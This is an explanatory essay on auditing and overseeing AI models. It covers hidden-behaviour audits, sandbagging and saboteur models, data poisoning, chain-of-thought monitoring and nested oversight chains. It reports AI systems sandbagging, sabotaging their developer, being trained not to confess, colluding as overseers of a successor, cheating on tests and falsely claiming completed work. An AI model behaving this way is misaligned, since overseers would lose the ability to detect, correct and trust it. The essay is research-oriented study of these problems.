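How a model had learned its behaviour made a large difference to the audits. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training not to confess, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Tools that read or changed a model's internal values raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the first group, but lowered it by 3 or 4 percentage points on the models with the stronger training. In the original game, the teams with access to the inside of the model won, but they also had the training data, which Sheshadri and colleagues never gave their agent.

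Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so an agent never risked a false accusation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added that risk by including innocent models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. At the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify those two without knowing how the models were trained. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three innocent ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

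Being allowed to train the models was more useful than this score suggests. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it didn't reliably identify the ones that were. An overseer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to identify them. But the researchers had installed the sandbagging directly, and they warn that it might be harder to remove from a model that had developed it in pursuit of its own goals.

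Anthropic had better results with models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two innocent versions. A human auditor with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although the agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two. The agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and averaging their scores obscured this evidence. For example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.04. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

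### Tracing behaviour back to examples

A person with the training data still has to know where in it to look. Training-data attribution is an attempt to estimate how much each example contributed to something the model does. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for millions of examples would take too much compute. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

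Let θ be the trained parameters, n the number of examples, and f the behaviour in question, such as the probability of a particular bad answer. Removing example z changes f by approximately

(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) measures how the loss on the example changes with the parameters, H measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum, and ∇f(θ) converts a change in the parameters into a change in behaviour.

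A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 9. The loss on each number x is (θ − x)²/2, so the best θ is the average, 4. For x = 9, the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change θ by −5/3, or about −1.7. The true change is −2.5, because the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate is poor because the 9 is one of only three examples. With a thousand examples and the same gradient, the error would be about 0.1%.

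In a network with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues did this for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They looked for training texts that had made a model more likely to say it didn't want to be shut down. For a small model, the most influential texts only shared some words with the answer, while for the largest they were related to it in theme. But in 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues had found that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining a neural network without a given example. They argued that the functions instead approximate the effect of small adjustments to the finished network.

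A practical safety test is whether removing the suspicious training examples fixes the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) tried this on data that causes emergent misalignment and on a real dataset for training assistants. Ordinary influence functions and the paper's new method, which traces a concept inside the model instead of one particular answer, both identified small sets of examples that caused much of the misalignment, and removing them reduced it. Ordinary influence functions tended to favour examples that resembled the behaviour in syntax, while the new method found examples closer to it in meaning.

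Different training data attribution methods can trace the same model behavior to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their preferred claim. A developer in a copyright dispute would have a motive to do this. An overseer who relies on a developer's attribution results should therefore ask which methods the developer tried, including those that found nothing.

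Attribution will probably also work less well when no small set of examples is responsible. In some of the subliminal learning experiments, much of the signal was how often each number appeared across the whole dataset, and removing a hundred lists would hardly change those frequencies.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An overseer who doesn't have the training data may still have a copy of the model from before its last round of training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random pieces of web text through models from before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in internal values at each of the first five token positions. Averaging tends to cancel out effects specific to one text, leaving mostly the change that fine-tuning made across all texts. They then looked at which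 words this average difference made more likely, and added a magnified version of it to the model's internal values while the model wrote.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, as in the owl experiment. The web text had nothing to do with animals, but the comparison produced words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they magnified the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

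They gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. It identified the broad subject for 91% of them after giving the models five prompts. An agent without these results identified it for 39%, even after fifty prompts. The first agent described the training in some detail for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

However, Minder and colleagues doubt that the method would work this well on ordinary commercial models. Nearly all the examples in each of their datasets were about one subject, so a model could reduce its loss by representing that subject regardless of the input. When they mixed in one piece of unrelated text for every fine-tuning example, none of the agents could reliably identify even the broad subject. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. The method therefore works best when a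 developer has secretly trained a model on one narrow subject, and less well for problems that arise from a varied mixture of training data. Other audits that use narrowly fine-tuned models may look more effective than they are for the same reason, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge about AuditBench.

The comparison requires very little knowledge of the acquisition history. In one test, the researchers used the pretrained model as the earlier copy, so all of the model's training as an assistant came between that copy and the fine-tuning. The agent still identified the fine-tuning about equally well.

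### Forecasting a trait from the data

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a way to find problems before training, using what they call persona vectors. They prompted a model to answer the same questions with and without a trait, such as sycophancy. The persona vector is the model's average internal activations when it shows the trait minus the average when it doesn't.

To predict how training on a dataset will change a model, they measured how far the dataset's answers lie along this vector and subtracted the same measure for the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the dataset's answers average 3.1 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 1.2, the difference of 1.9 predicts that training will make the model more sycophantic. In their experiments with evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, larger differences went with larger changes in the trained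 model. The method also flagged examples in real chat data that a language model had missed when it screened the text. It requires the candidate data and the model that will be trained on it, but no knowledge of how that model was made. The main limitation is that someone has to name the trait first.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to do without a persona vector. They averaged the internal values that the training examples produce in a model, then added this average to the model's values as it answered test questions. Their datasets appeared harmless, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in them. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named the favourite in question:

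| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The Reagan forecast predicted an increase but not its size, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Training on the control data, which wasn't supposed to promote New York, also nearly eliminated that answer, so the drop apparently came from something about the training that the average of the data didn't capture. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added values and reported the best result, but someone making a real forecast wouldn't know which strength was best.

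The method takes about 450 seconds of computing, while the training takes roughly 1,700 to 2,500. It could help overseers decide which of many datasets to examine first, but it provides only weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

Other researchers have used persona vectors to prevent a trait instead of predicting it. If developers add the vector during training, the training itself shifts the model less in that direction. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on data that displays a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%, and adding the vector only partly suppressed the increase. Adding the vector also changed how the models responded to harmful requests, usually but not always for the better. Developers who use this technique should therefore test for more than the trait they are trying to prevent.

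An overseer who wants to follow a model over time needs to know how long a persona vector remains valid. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for four of these vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at successive checkpoints, and found that they formed early in pretraining and could still steer the model after its later training. If this holds for other traits, overseers could start monitoring them long before the model becomes an assistant, which would partly answer Barnett's complaint that networks early in training offer nothing to inspect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to map which traits training had encouraged or discouraged in two finished models, but left open whether such a map remains accurate after fine-tuning.

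### Knowing which evidence to trust

Some facts about a model's training help an overseer judge other evidence, even if they don't show what is wrong with the model. The simplest example is how the model answers when asked whether it has a hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models that had learned their behaviour from documents confessed in answer to about 51% of prompts. The rate was about 2% after the stronger kind of training not to confess. If each answer were independent, a model with the 51% rate would get through ten prompts without confessing less than once in a thousand times, while a model with the 2% rate would do so about 82% of the time. Ten denials are therefore strong evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour if it would otherwise confess at the higher rate, but almost worthless if it may have had the stronger training. The transcripts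 alone may not show which case applies.

An audit that finds nothing has the same problem. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never raises a false alarm. The best tool in AuditBench found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 12%. In the hardest group, the average tool found only 22.2%, so finding nothing lowers the chance to about 44%. An overseer who doesn't know which group a model resembles can't tell how much a clean result should lower their estimate.

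The confessions also suggest that models can report some of what training has done to them. Earlier research taught a model a behaviour and then had it describe that same behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets a more useful goal: having a model describe side effects its developers didn't intend. The developers of the insecure-code models would have wanted this kind of warning, but they could have relied on it only if they knew that no earlier training had rewarded the model for reassuring answers.

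Written reasoning is probably the most important case. Many current models write out their thoughts before they answer, and an overseer can read them. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued that this gives overseers a valuable but fragile opportunity. On a hard task, a model may need to write down intermediate steps because it can't do all the work internally, so a harmful plan might appear in the text. Such plans might stop appearing if developers train models to make their reasoning look good, or adopt designs that reason without words. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how informative the reasoning is and consider this when deciding how to train.

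Knowing what a model was rewarded for helps an overseer judge its written reasoning. In the OpenAI experiment, penalizing a model for openly planning to cheat removed the plans but not the cheating. Innocent reasoning is therefore better evidence if nobody rewarded the model for writing it. Treutlein and colleagues deleted the private reasoning from the examples before training their saboteur models on them, so the training did not directly shape what the models wrote in their private reasoning. During the audit, one of the saboteurs wrote there that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

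Even reasoning that training did not reward leaves things out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. At a rate of 25%, a model that used a hint would fail to mention it three times out of four, so silence is weak evidence that the model didn't use one and is much less informative than an admission.

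Later that year Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did considerably better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers, especially when the model reasoned at length. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't appear to make the reasoning much less informative. This is encouraging for models whose developers rewarded only the final result, but it doesn't extend to models whose developers also scored the reasoning. An overseer can't tell the two kinds of model apart by reading what they write, so someone has to disclose how the developers calculated the reward.

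### What auditors are allowed to see

Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished several levels of access in a 2024 paper on audits. With black-box access, which they argued isn't enough for a rigorous audit, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the parameters and internal values, so the auditor can use interpretability tools or fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and uses the model, such as the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. The facts about rewards and training against confession are all outside-the-box information, and some of them could be stated in one sentence.

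In the original auditing game, the losing team had black-box access and the winning teams had white-box access plus the training data. In AuditBench, however, the best tools were black-box. The two results are compatible if the value of white-box access depends on the auditor having some idea of what to look for. The AuditBench agent examined a model that cheated on programming tests, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal values into more interpretable features. It saw features related to programming contests, but then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. An auditor who knew that the training had included programming tests would have had a better chance of making the connection.

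Information about how people use a model can also improve an audit. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code from actual deployments. They scored the audit's transcripts against real ones to measure how hard the two were to tell apart, and the audit's score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often the models cheated didn't change significantly. More realistic tests reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises the audit, but a third party needs the developer's help to build them.

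Outside evaluators have often had much less to work with than the winning teams in the auditing game. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy, self-preservation and other problems. Each company ran its own tests, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). This let the testers see more of what the models themselves would do, but switching off safeguards doesn't reveal the training data or what the developers had rewarded.

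Developers have reasons to withhold information about training, including trade secrets, privacy and the risk of theft. An auditor could work on the developer's premises or send programs to run on the data without taking a copy. But an auditor who receives only a description of the training has to trust that the description is true.

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check such a claim, called proof of training data. The developer keeps the code, the training data in order and regular checkpoints, and fixes the random choices in advance in a way that the verifier can confirm. The verifier can then choose two checkpoints, repeat the training between them and check whether the resulting parameters nearly match those of the later one. The match can't be exact, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. A network also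 temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data that supposedly came just before it, the developer's account is probably false.

Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier has to repeat only a sample of it. Suppose a run is divided into 1,000 segments, and the developer has lied about ten of them. A verifier who repeats 300 segments at random has about a 97% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the developer lied about only one segment, the chance of including it is 30%.

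A dishonest developer may need only one stretch of the training run to implant a hidden behaviour. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a hidden trigger in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models had trained on far more ordinary text. To rule out tampering on that scale, a verifier needs evidence about nearly the entire run. The verifier also needs to recognise harmful documents, which can look harmless. For example, lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for owls can pass that preference to another model trained on them.

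## Can trust be passed up a chain of ever stronger agents?

The owl experiment was a chain of two models, one that wrote the training data and one that learned from it. Developers are starting to build longer chains, in which each generation of agents helps to design, train or test the next. An overseer of the tenth generation could not check all the work of the previous nine, but might not have to if the overseer had good reason to trust the first agent and each agent had good reason to trust the one it helped to make.

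### When an agent designs a method

Much of *Towards formalizing universality* is about methods that people trust because those methods have worked in the past. But people also trust things they have hardly tested. A programmer expects new code to work because they know why each line is there, and a few tests are enough to catch small mistakes.

An agent can have reasons of this kind too. Suppose an agent, f, forecasts floods. It works out from maps that two rivers share a source, and it designs a program, g, that uses the level of one river to predict the level of the other. Nobody has used g yet, so it has no track record. Christiano argues that outsiders would trust g because they trust f and f trusts g. An overseer that knows everything f knows can do better, because it also knows about the shared source and can see for itself why g should work. It then has to keep up with g, as it did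 with f, but it now has f's knowledge as well as its own. If g designs another method, the overseer can repeat the argument.

Here the overseer learns why f built g the way it did, which is part of how g became capable. The overseer doesn't need to know about every draft that f threw away.

Christiano was tentatively optimistic about agents that design other agents, and much more worried about opaque methods that happen to work. But his argument requires the designing agent, f, to have a reason for designing the new agent, g, as it did. If f generates a thousand programs and keeps the one with the best score, its only information about g is that g scored well, and an overseer with all of f's information has no other basis for judging g.

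Some current self-improving agents work in roughly this way. They edit their own code, producing a branching tree of versions, and the search favours versions that do well on programming benchmarks. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a version's benchmark score doesn't match its potential for further improvement, and they propose judging a version by its descendants instead. A high score may therefore be a poor reason to let an agent build its successor, even if it justifies letting the agent write code.

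The agent may also trust its creation for a reason that shouldn't reassure the overseer. If f has a hidden objective and builds g to serve it, f is right to rely on g, but the overseer isn't. An overseer who knew everything f knew would know that g serves this objective, but one who had only read f's design notes might not.

### One bad link

Every stage of iterated amplification after A₀ relies on the same step, in which a person helped by copies of one trustworthy model should be able to validate the next. This is an argument by induction, where a conclusion holds for every case if it holds for the first and each case leads to the next.

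Suppose A₆ has a hidden objective that its overseers missed, and copies of A₆ do most of the overseeing of A₇. The copies can give high ratings to behaviour that serves their objective and report that they found nothing wrong, so the person in charge sees the same kind of reports as before. More inspections won't help if copies of A₆ carry them out, and by A₉, the original fault may be three generations away from anything the person looks at.

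An honest error can do less damage than a hidden objective. If A₆ has a mistaken belief about chemistry, A₇ might notice that experiments contradict it, and nobody has a reason to stop A₇ from saying so. A hidden objective is more likely to survive because the agents that have it also do the checking.

If developers later discover the fault, they have to discard or re-examine every model that A₆ helped to make, so they need to know which models helped to train which. This is a very small part of the acquisition history, but testing A₉'s behaviour might not reveal it.

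How quickly confidence falls along a chain depends on why links fail. If they fail independently, small risks add up, as in the debate argument with a hundred steps. But developers would probably check every link with similar methods. Suppose there is a 90% chance that these methods catch every fault, and a 10% chance that they always miss one kind. The chain then has at least a 90% chance of holding, whether it has ten links or a thousand. Repeating the same inspection adds little confidence in this case, so developers would gain more from a second method that doesn't share the first one's weakness.

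### Approving a successor without predicting it

IBM's programmers couldn't predict the moves their computer Deep Blue made when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If they could have, they would have been as good at chess as Deep Blue. But they knew how it searched through possible games, and *Vingean reflection* points out that this gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win and reasoning effectively about how.

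The same limit applies to an agent that builds a smarter agent. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls it the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. A builder that could predict everything its successor would do would already be as smart as the successor, so a builder has to approve a smarter successor on more general grounds.

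Size imposes a similar limit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, and its models have to fit inside that world. An agent has no room for a complete simulation of a successor larger than itself.

General grounds for trusting a machine are easier to find in some cases than in others. Soares and Fallenstein think engineers could use existing program verification methods to ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. This would be harder for an AI general running an entire war, because it would have far more freedom and could invent strategies that nobody had considered when writing the rules.

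### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 two MIRI researchers, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, tried to describe such a builder mathematically. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the simplest version, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof called T.

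Suppose the builder wants to make a successor that also uses T. The builder can prove from the successor's design that it will act only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. This guarantee covers every action the successor might take, so the builder doesn't have to predict any of them and the Vingean principle holds.

The builder now knows that T proves the safety of whatever the successor does. It needs to conclude that whatever the successor does is safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 rules out this step, even though the builder relies on T for its own decisions. If T is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves C, then C is true" only for claims C that it can prove anyway.

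To see why, let C be the claim "opening the dam is safe", and suppose T includes the rule "if T proves C, then C is true". Logicians know how to construct a sentence, L, that refers to itself and means "if T proves L, then C is true". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that T proves L. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of C in T.
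2. By the extra rule, C is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish that if T proves L, then C is true. But that is the sentence L, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T proves L, step 3 implies that C is true.

The argument involves no inspection of the dam, and it works just as well for any other claim. If T included the rule for every claim, T would therefore prove that every action is safe and that 0 = 1. Without the rule, the builder can approve an action by the successor only if it can prove for itself that the action is safe. The builder would have to check the successor's possible actions in advance, which it was trying to avoid.

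A person who has used T for years and trusts it can look at both agents and see that they are equally reliable. The builder can't prove this using only the rules it shares with the successor, but that doesn't mean the successor is flawed.

### Ways around the obstacle

One remedy is to give each successor weaker rules than its predecessor. Adding an axiom to T that says T's proofs are sound produces a stronger system, T+1. An agent that uses T+1 can approve agents that use T, an agent that uses T+2 can approve agents that use T+1, and so on. An agent that starts with T+10 can therefore have only ten generations of descendants. Starting at a higher level only delays the last generation, even if that level is infinite, because any sequence of steps down from it is finite.

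The descendants also become less capable. In one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a branching hydra that keeps growing new ones. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player always beats a hydra of any particular height, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. Adding the axiom that its proofs are sound makes the general proof possible. A builder with this axiom would know that the player always wins, while its successor, limited to ordinary arithmetic, could check only one height at a time.

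Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline. The first uses an endless series of rule sets, each of which trusts the next as long as some condition holds. The agent can confirm the condition for any generation it looks at but can't prove that it holds for every generation, and this gap prevents the contradiction. However, the agent can also prove that the condition fails somewhere. In their example, it therefore believes that standard set theory contradicts itself, which very few mathematicians think.

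In the second approach, the rules include a number, k, whose value the builder never learns, and each act of trust lowers k by one. If k is greater than zero and the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the builder concludes that it is safe for k − 1 steps. People outside the system can prove that the system stays consistent however large k is, so they know the trust need not run out after any particular number of generations. But it is unclear what k would mean to a real agent or why the agent should believe in it.

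Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein note that many of the obstacles carry over to early systems for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an idealised reasoner that learns to trust its own later probabilities, but the reasoner would be far too slow to use.

Engineers could also leave one part of the system, the proof checker, unchanged. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a self-modifying program to supply a proof with each modification. If the program can't alter the checker, the people who installed it have to trust its rules, and the program never needs to prove that those rules are sound. However, the program also can't improve the checker, and someone still has to state what each proof must show.

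Whether this matters for real agents depends on how much confidence each link needs. People who worked on the obstacle had in mind systems that modify themselves a huge number of times. If a system makes a billion modifications and its designers want a 99% chance that none of them goes badly wrong, each modification can have at most about a one in 100 billion chance of failure. Informal reasoning is unlikely to provide that much confidence, but a proof might. But today's developers replace their main models only a few times a year, and they don't prove that the new ones are safe. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because these were the best available model of reasoning about a successor in general terms.

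### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can study a single link in the chain experimentally by having a weaker model train a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which OpenAI first released in 2023. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones. The small model stands for a human overseer, and the large one for an agent that can do things the human can't.

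They needed a measure of how much of the large model's ability survived this flawed teaching. They called it the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak model's score) / (strong ceiling − weak model's score)

The strong ceiling is what the large model scores after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60, the student it trained scores 72, and the strong ceiling is 80. The student gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered is 0.6. It would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher, and 1 if the student reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

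Student models nearly always outperformed their teachers, but by widely varying amounts. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and strongest student |
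| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of intermediate models |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Extra training on conversations without ratings added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

The third task is the most relevant to oversight, because it is what a reward model does. Weak supervision also worked worst on this task.

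For the chess chain, Burns and colleagues had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a still larger one, which taught the largest. This worked better than having the small model teach the largest directly, and accuracy kept rising as the final student grew. But in preliminary tests the chain helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues suggest that smaller steps helped in chess because a wide gap between teacher and student hurts there, but not in the other two tasks.

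Burns and colleagues think students outperform their teachers because they can already do the task. The student learned what good code looks like in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to get it to use that knowledge. If so, the result depends as much on how the student acquired its capabilities as on its overseer. Rewarding the student's confidence makes that history matter more, because the student becomes more likely to keep its own answer when the teacher disagrees. This helps when the student is right, but if pretraining led it to predict confidently but wrongly what its overseer wanted, the same technique could reinforce the error.

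The experiments may also make the problem look easier than it is. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they could learn to repeat human errors more readily than these students copied the errors of small models. And many of the test questions resemble text that the students had seen in pretraining, whereas nobody has written down the superhuman knowledge that an overseer might need to draw out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this second worry by having AlexNet, an old image network, label pictures for a newer one that had learned from unlabelled images. The student still recovered about 40 to 60% of the gap.

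### When the student learns the mistakes

A later essay with the same title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), explains why the effect shouldn't last indefinitely. A student learning from a textbook full of typos can still learn correct grammar if the typos follow no rule the student can grasp, because the student treats them as noise. Theoretical work supports this picture, finding that a strong model improves on its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making others. But a strong enough student could also learn the pattern of the typos, and would then copy them.

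A student may have to be much stronger than its teacher before it can imitate the teacher. The essay compares this with software that imitates old games consoles, which needs a far more powerful computer than the original. This could explain why Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers less than smaller ones did. But it means that good results with a moderate gap in strength between student and teacher don't show what will happen with a larger one.

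The essay adds that the explanation from pretraining suggests a limit. If the weak labels mainly bring out the best behaviour in the student's pretraining data, the method may stop at the level of the best humans in many areas. It could also work less well as more AI-written text enters that data, because a student trained on a lot of a weak model's output will imitate that model more easily. Developers can't judge this risk from the student's test scores alone, so they would want to know what it was trained on.

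The essay's remedy is to treat a teacher's labels as limited evidence. Suppose each label doubles the odds in favour of some mistaken rule that the teacher follows. After ten labels, odds of 1 to 1 have become 1,024 to 1, and the student is practically certain of the rule. If instead the first label multiplies the odds by 2, the next by the square root of 2, the next by the fourth root of 2, and so on, the odds never exceed 4 to 1, however many labels the teacher supplies. The student can then learn from the teacher and still reject the rule if it has better evidence from elsewhere. The proposal is mathematical, with no experiments, and someone has to decide how much weight to give a particular teacher. The essay does not claim to offer new hope for superhuman performance.

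The performance gap recovered is also an average, so even a student with a score of 0.9 could have a hidden objective. Researchers can calculate the score only where they know the correct answers.

### How many steps should a chain have?

The student in these experiments wasn't trying to defeat its teacher. Engels and colleagues studied that harder case in their 2025 work on oversight games. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. If a player's rating is d points below the opponent's, the player's expected score is

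1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player 400 points behind therefore has about a 9% chance of winning, ignoring draws.

Engels and colleagues gave each model a rating for general ability, and separate ratings in each game for overseeing and for getting past an overseer. They modelled each game rating as flat where the model is too weak to play the game at all, then rising in a straight line with general ability, then flat again where further ability no longer helps. The slopes can differ between games and between the two sides. A 400-point lead in general ability might give the stronger model a large advantage in some games, while in others the overseer might have the easier job and could win anyway.

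In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Splitting a large gap into smaller ones makes each contest easier, but the overseer has to win all of them. Suppose the overseer's role is worth 400 points in some game, and the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer:

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance of winning each contest | Chance of winning them all |
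|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

A long chain of small steps isn't always safer than a short one. Two steps are best in this example, because beyond that the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the overseer's role carried no advantage, going from one step to two would lower the chance of success from about 9% to 6%.

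Engels and colleagues then used their fitted curves to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points. They estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about detecting hidden enemies), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated conflict.

These figures give little hope that nesting alone will solve the problem. But they assume that the stronger model tries to beat its overseer at every step, so they aren't estimates of how often a real chain would fail. A developer with independent evidence that a model isn't an adversary can reasonably expect better odds. The figures were also calculated from games between current models, and real overseers could inspect a model's parameters or training data, restrict what it can do, or try again after a failure.

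### Letting agents do the safety research

Developers are already giving agents a large part in building their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so the figures depend partly on those models' judgement.

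Some researchers also want agents to take over much of the alignment work. Joshua Clymer argued in 2025 that developers may not have to work out for themselves how to control a vastly superhuman system. They could build agents about as capable as top human experts, gather evidence that these agents are trustworthy, and hand the remaining research to them. People would have to validate agents near their own level, which is much easier than validating a superintelligence. The agents could then work faster and in greater numbers than human researchers, and pass the task to better agents when they were ready.

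In a typical version of this plan, people first establish that an initial agent isn't scheming. That agent then helps them write a safety assessment of the next agent, which estimates how likely the next agent is to be scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy the new agent, and it helps to assess its successor. As the agents improve, people delegate more of the research to them. The argument has the same form as iterated amplification, but each step relies on research instead of a training signal.

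The first link matters a great deal. Soares and Fallenstein accepted in 2014 that early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the work of designing safer ones, provided people could trust the systems' research. But they argued that people cannot safely delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent that has incentives to deceive its programmers. They therefore wanted people to work first on the parts of the problem that would be hardest to delegate. Clymer's proposal depends on people being able to tell whether the agents have such incentives, which process-focused evaluation tries to find out.

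Other researchers argued in 2026 that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. Experts can disagree about fuzzy tasks, and on some of them human judgement is systematically wrong. Safety assessments depend on fuzzy tasks because developers can't put an agent in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to study indirect evidence, such as the results of honesty tests, and judge how much it shows.

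If people reward agents for research that looks right, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people can't see. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Current agents already mislead people about difficult work. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Reviewers can often catch these failures today, but an unjustified claim about what an experiment means is much harder to catch than a program that doesn't run.

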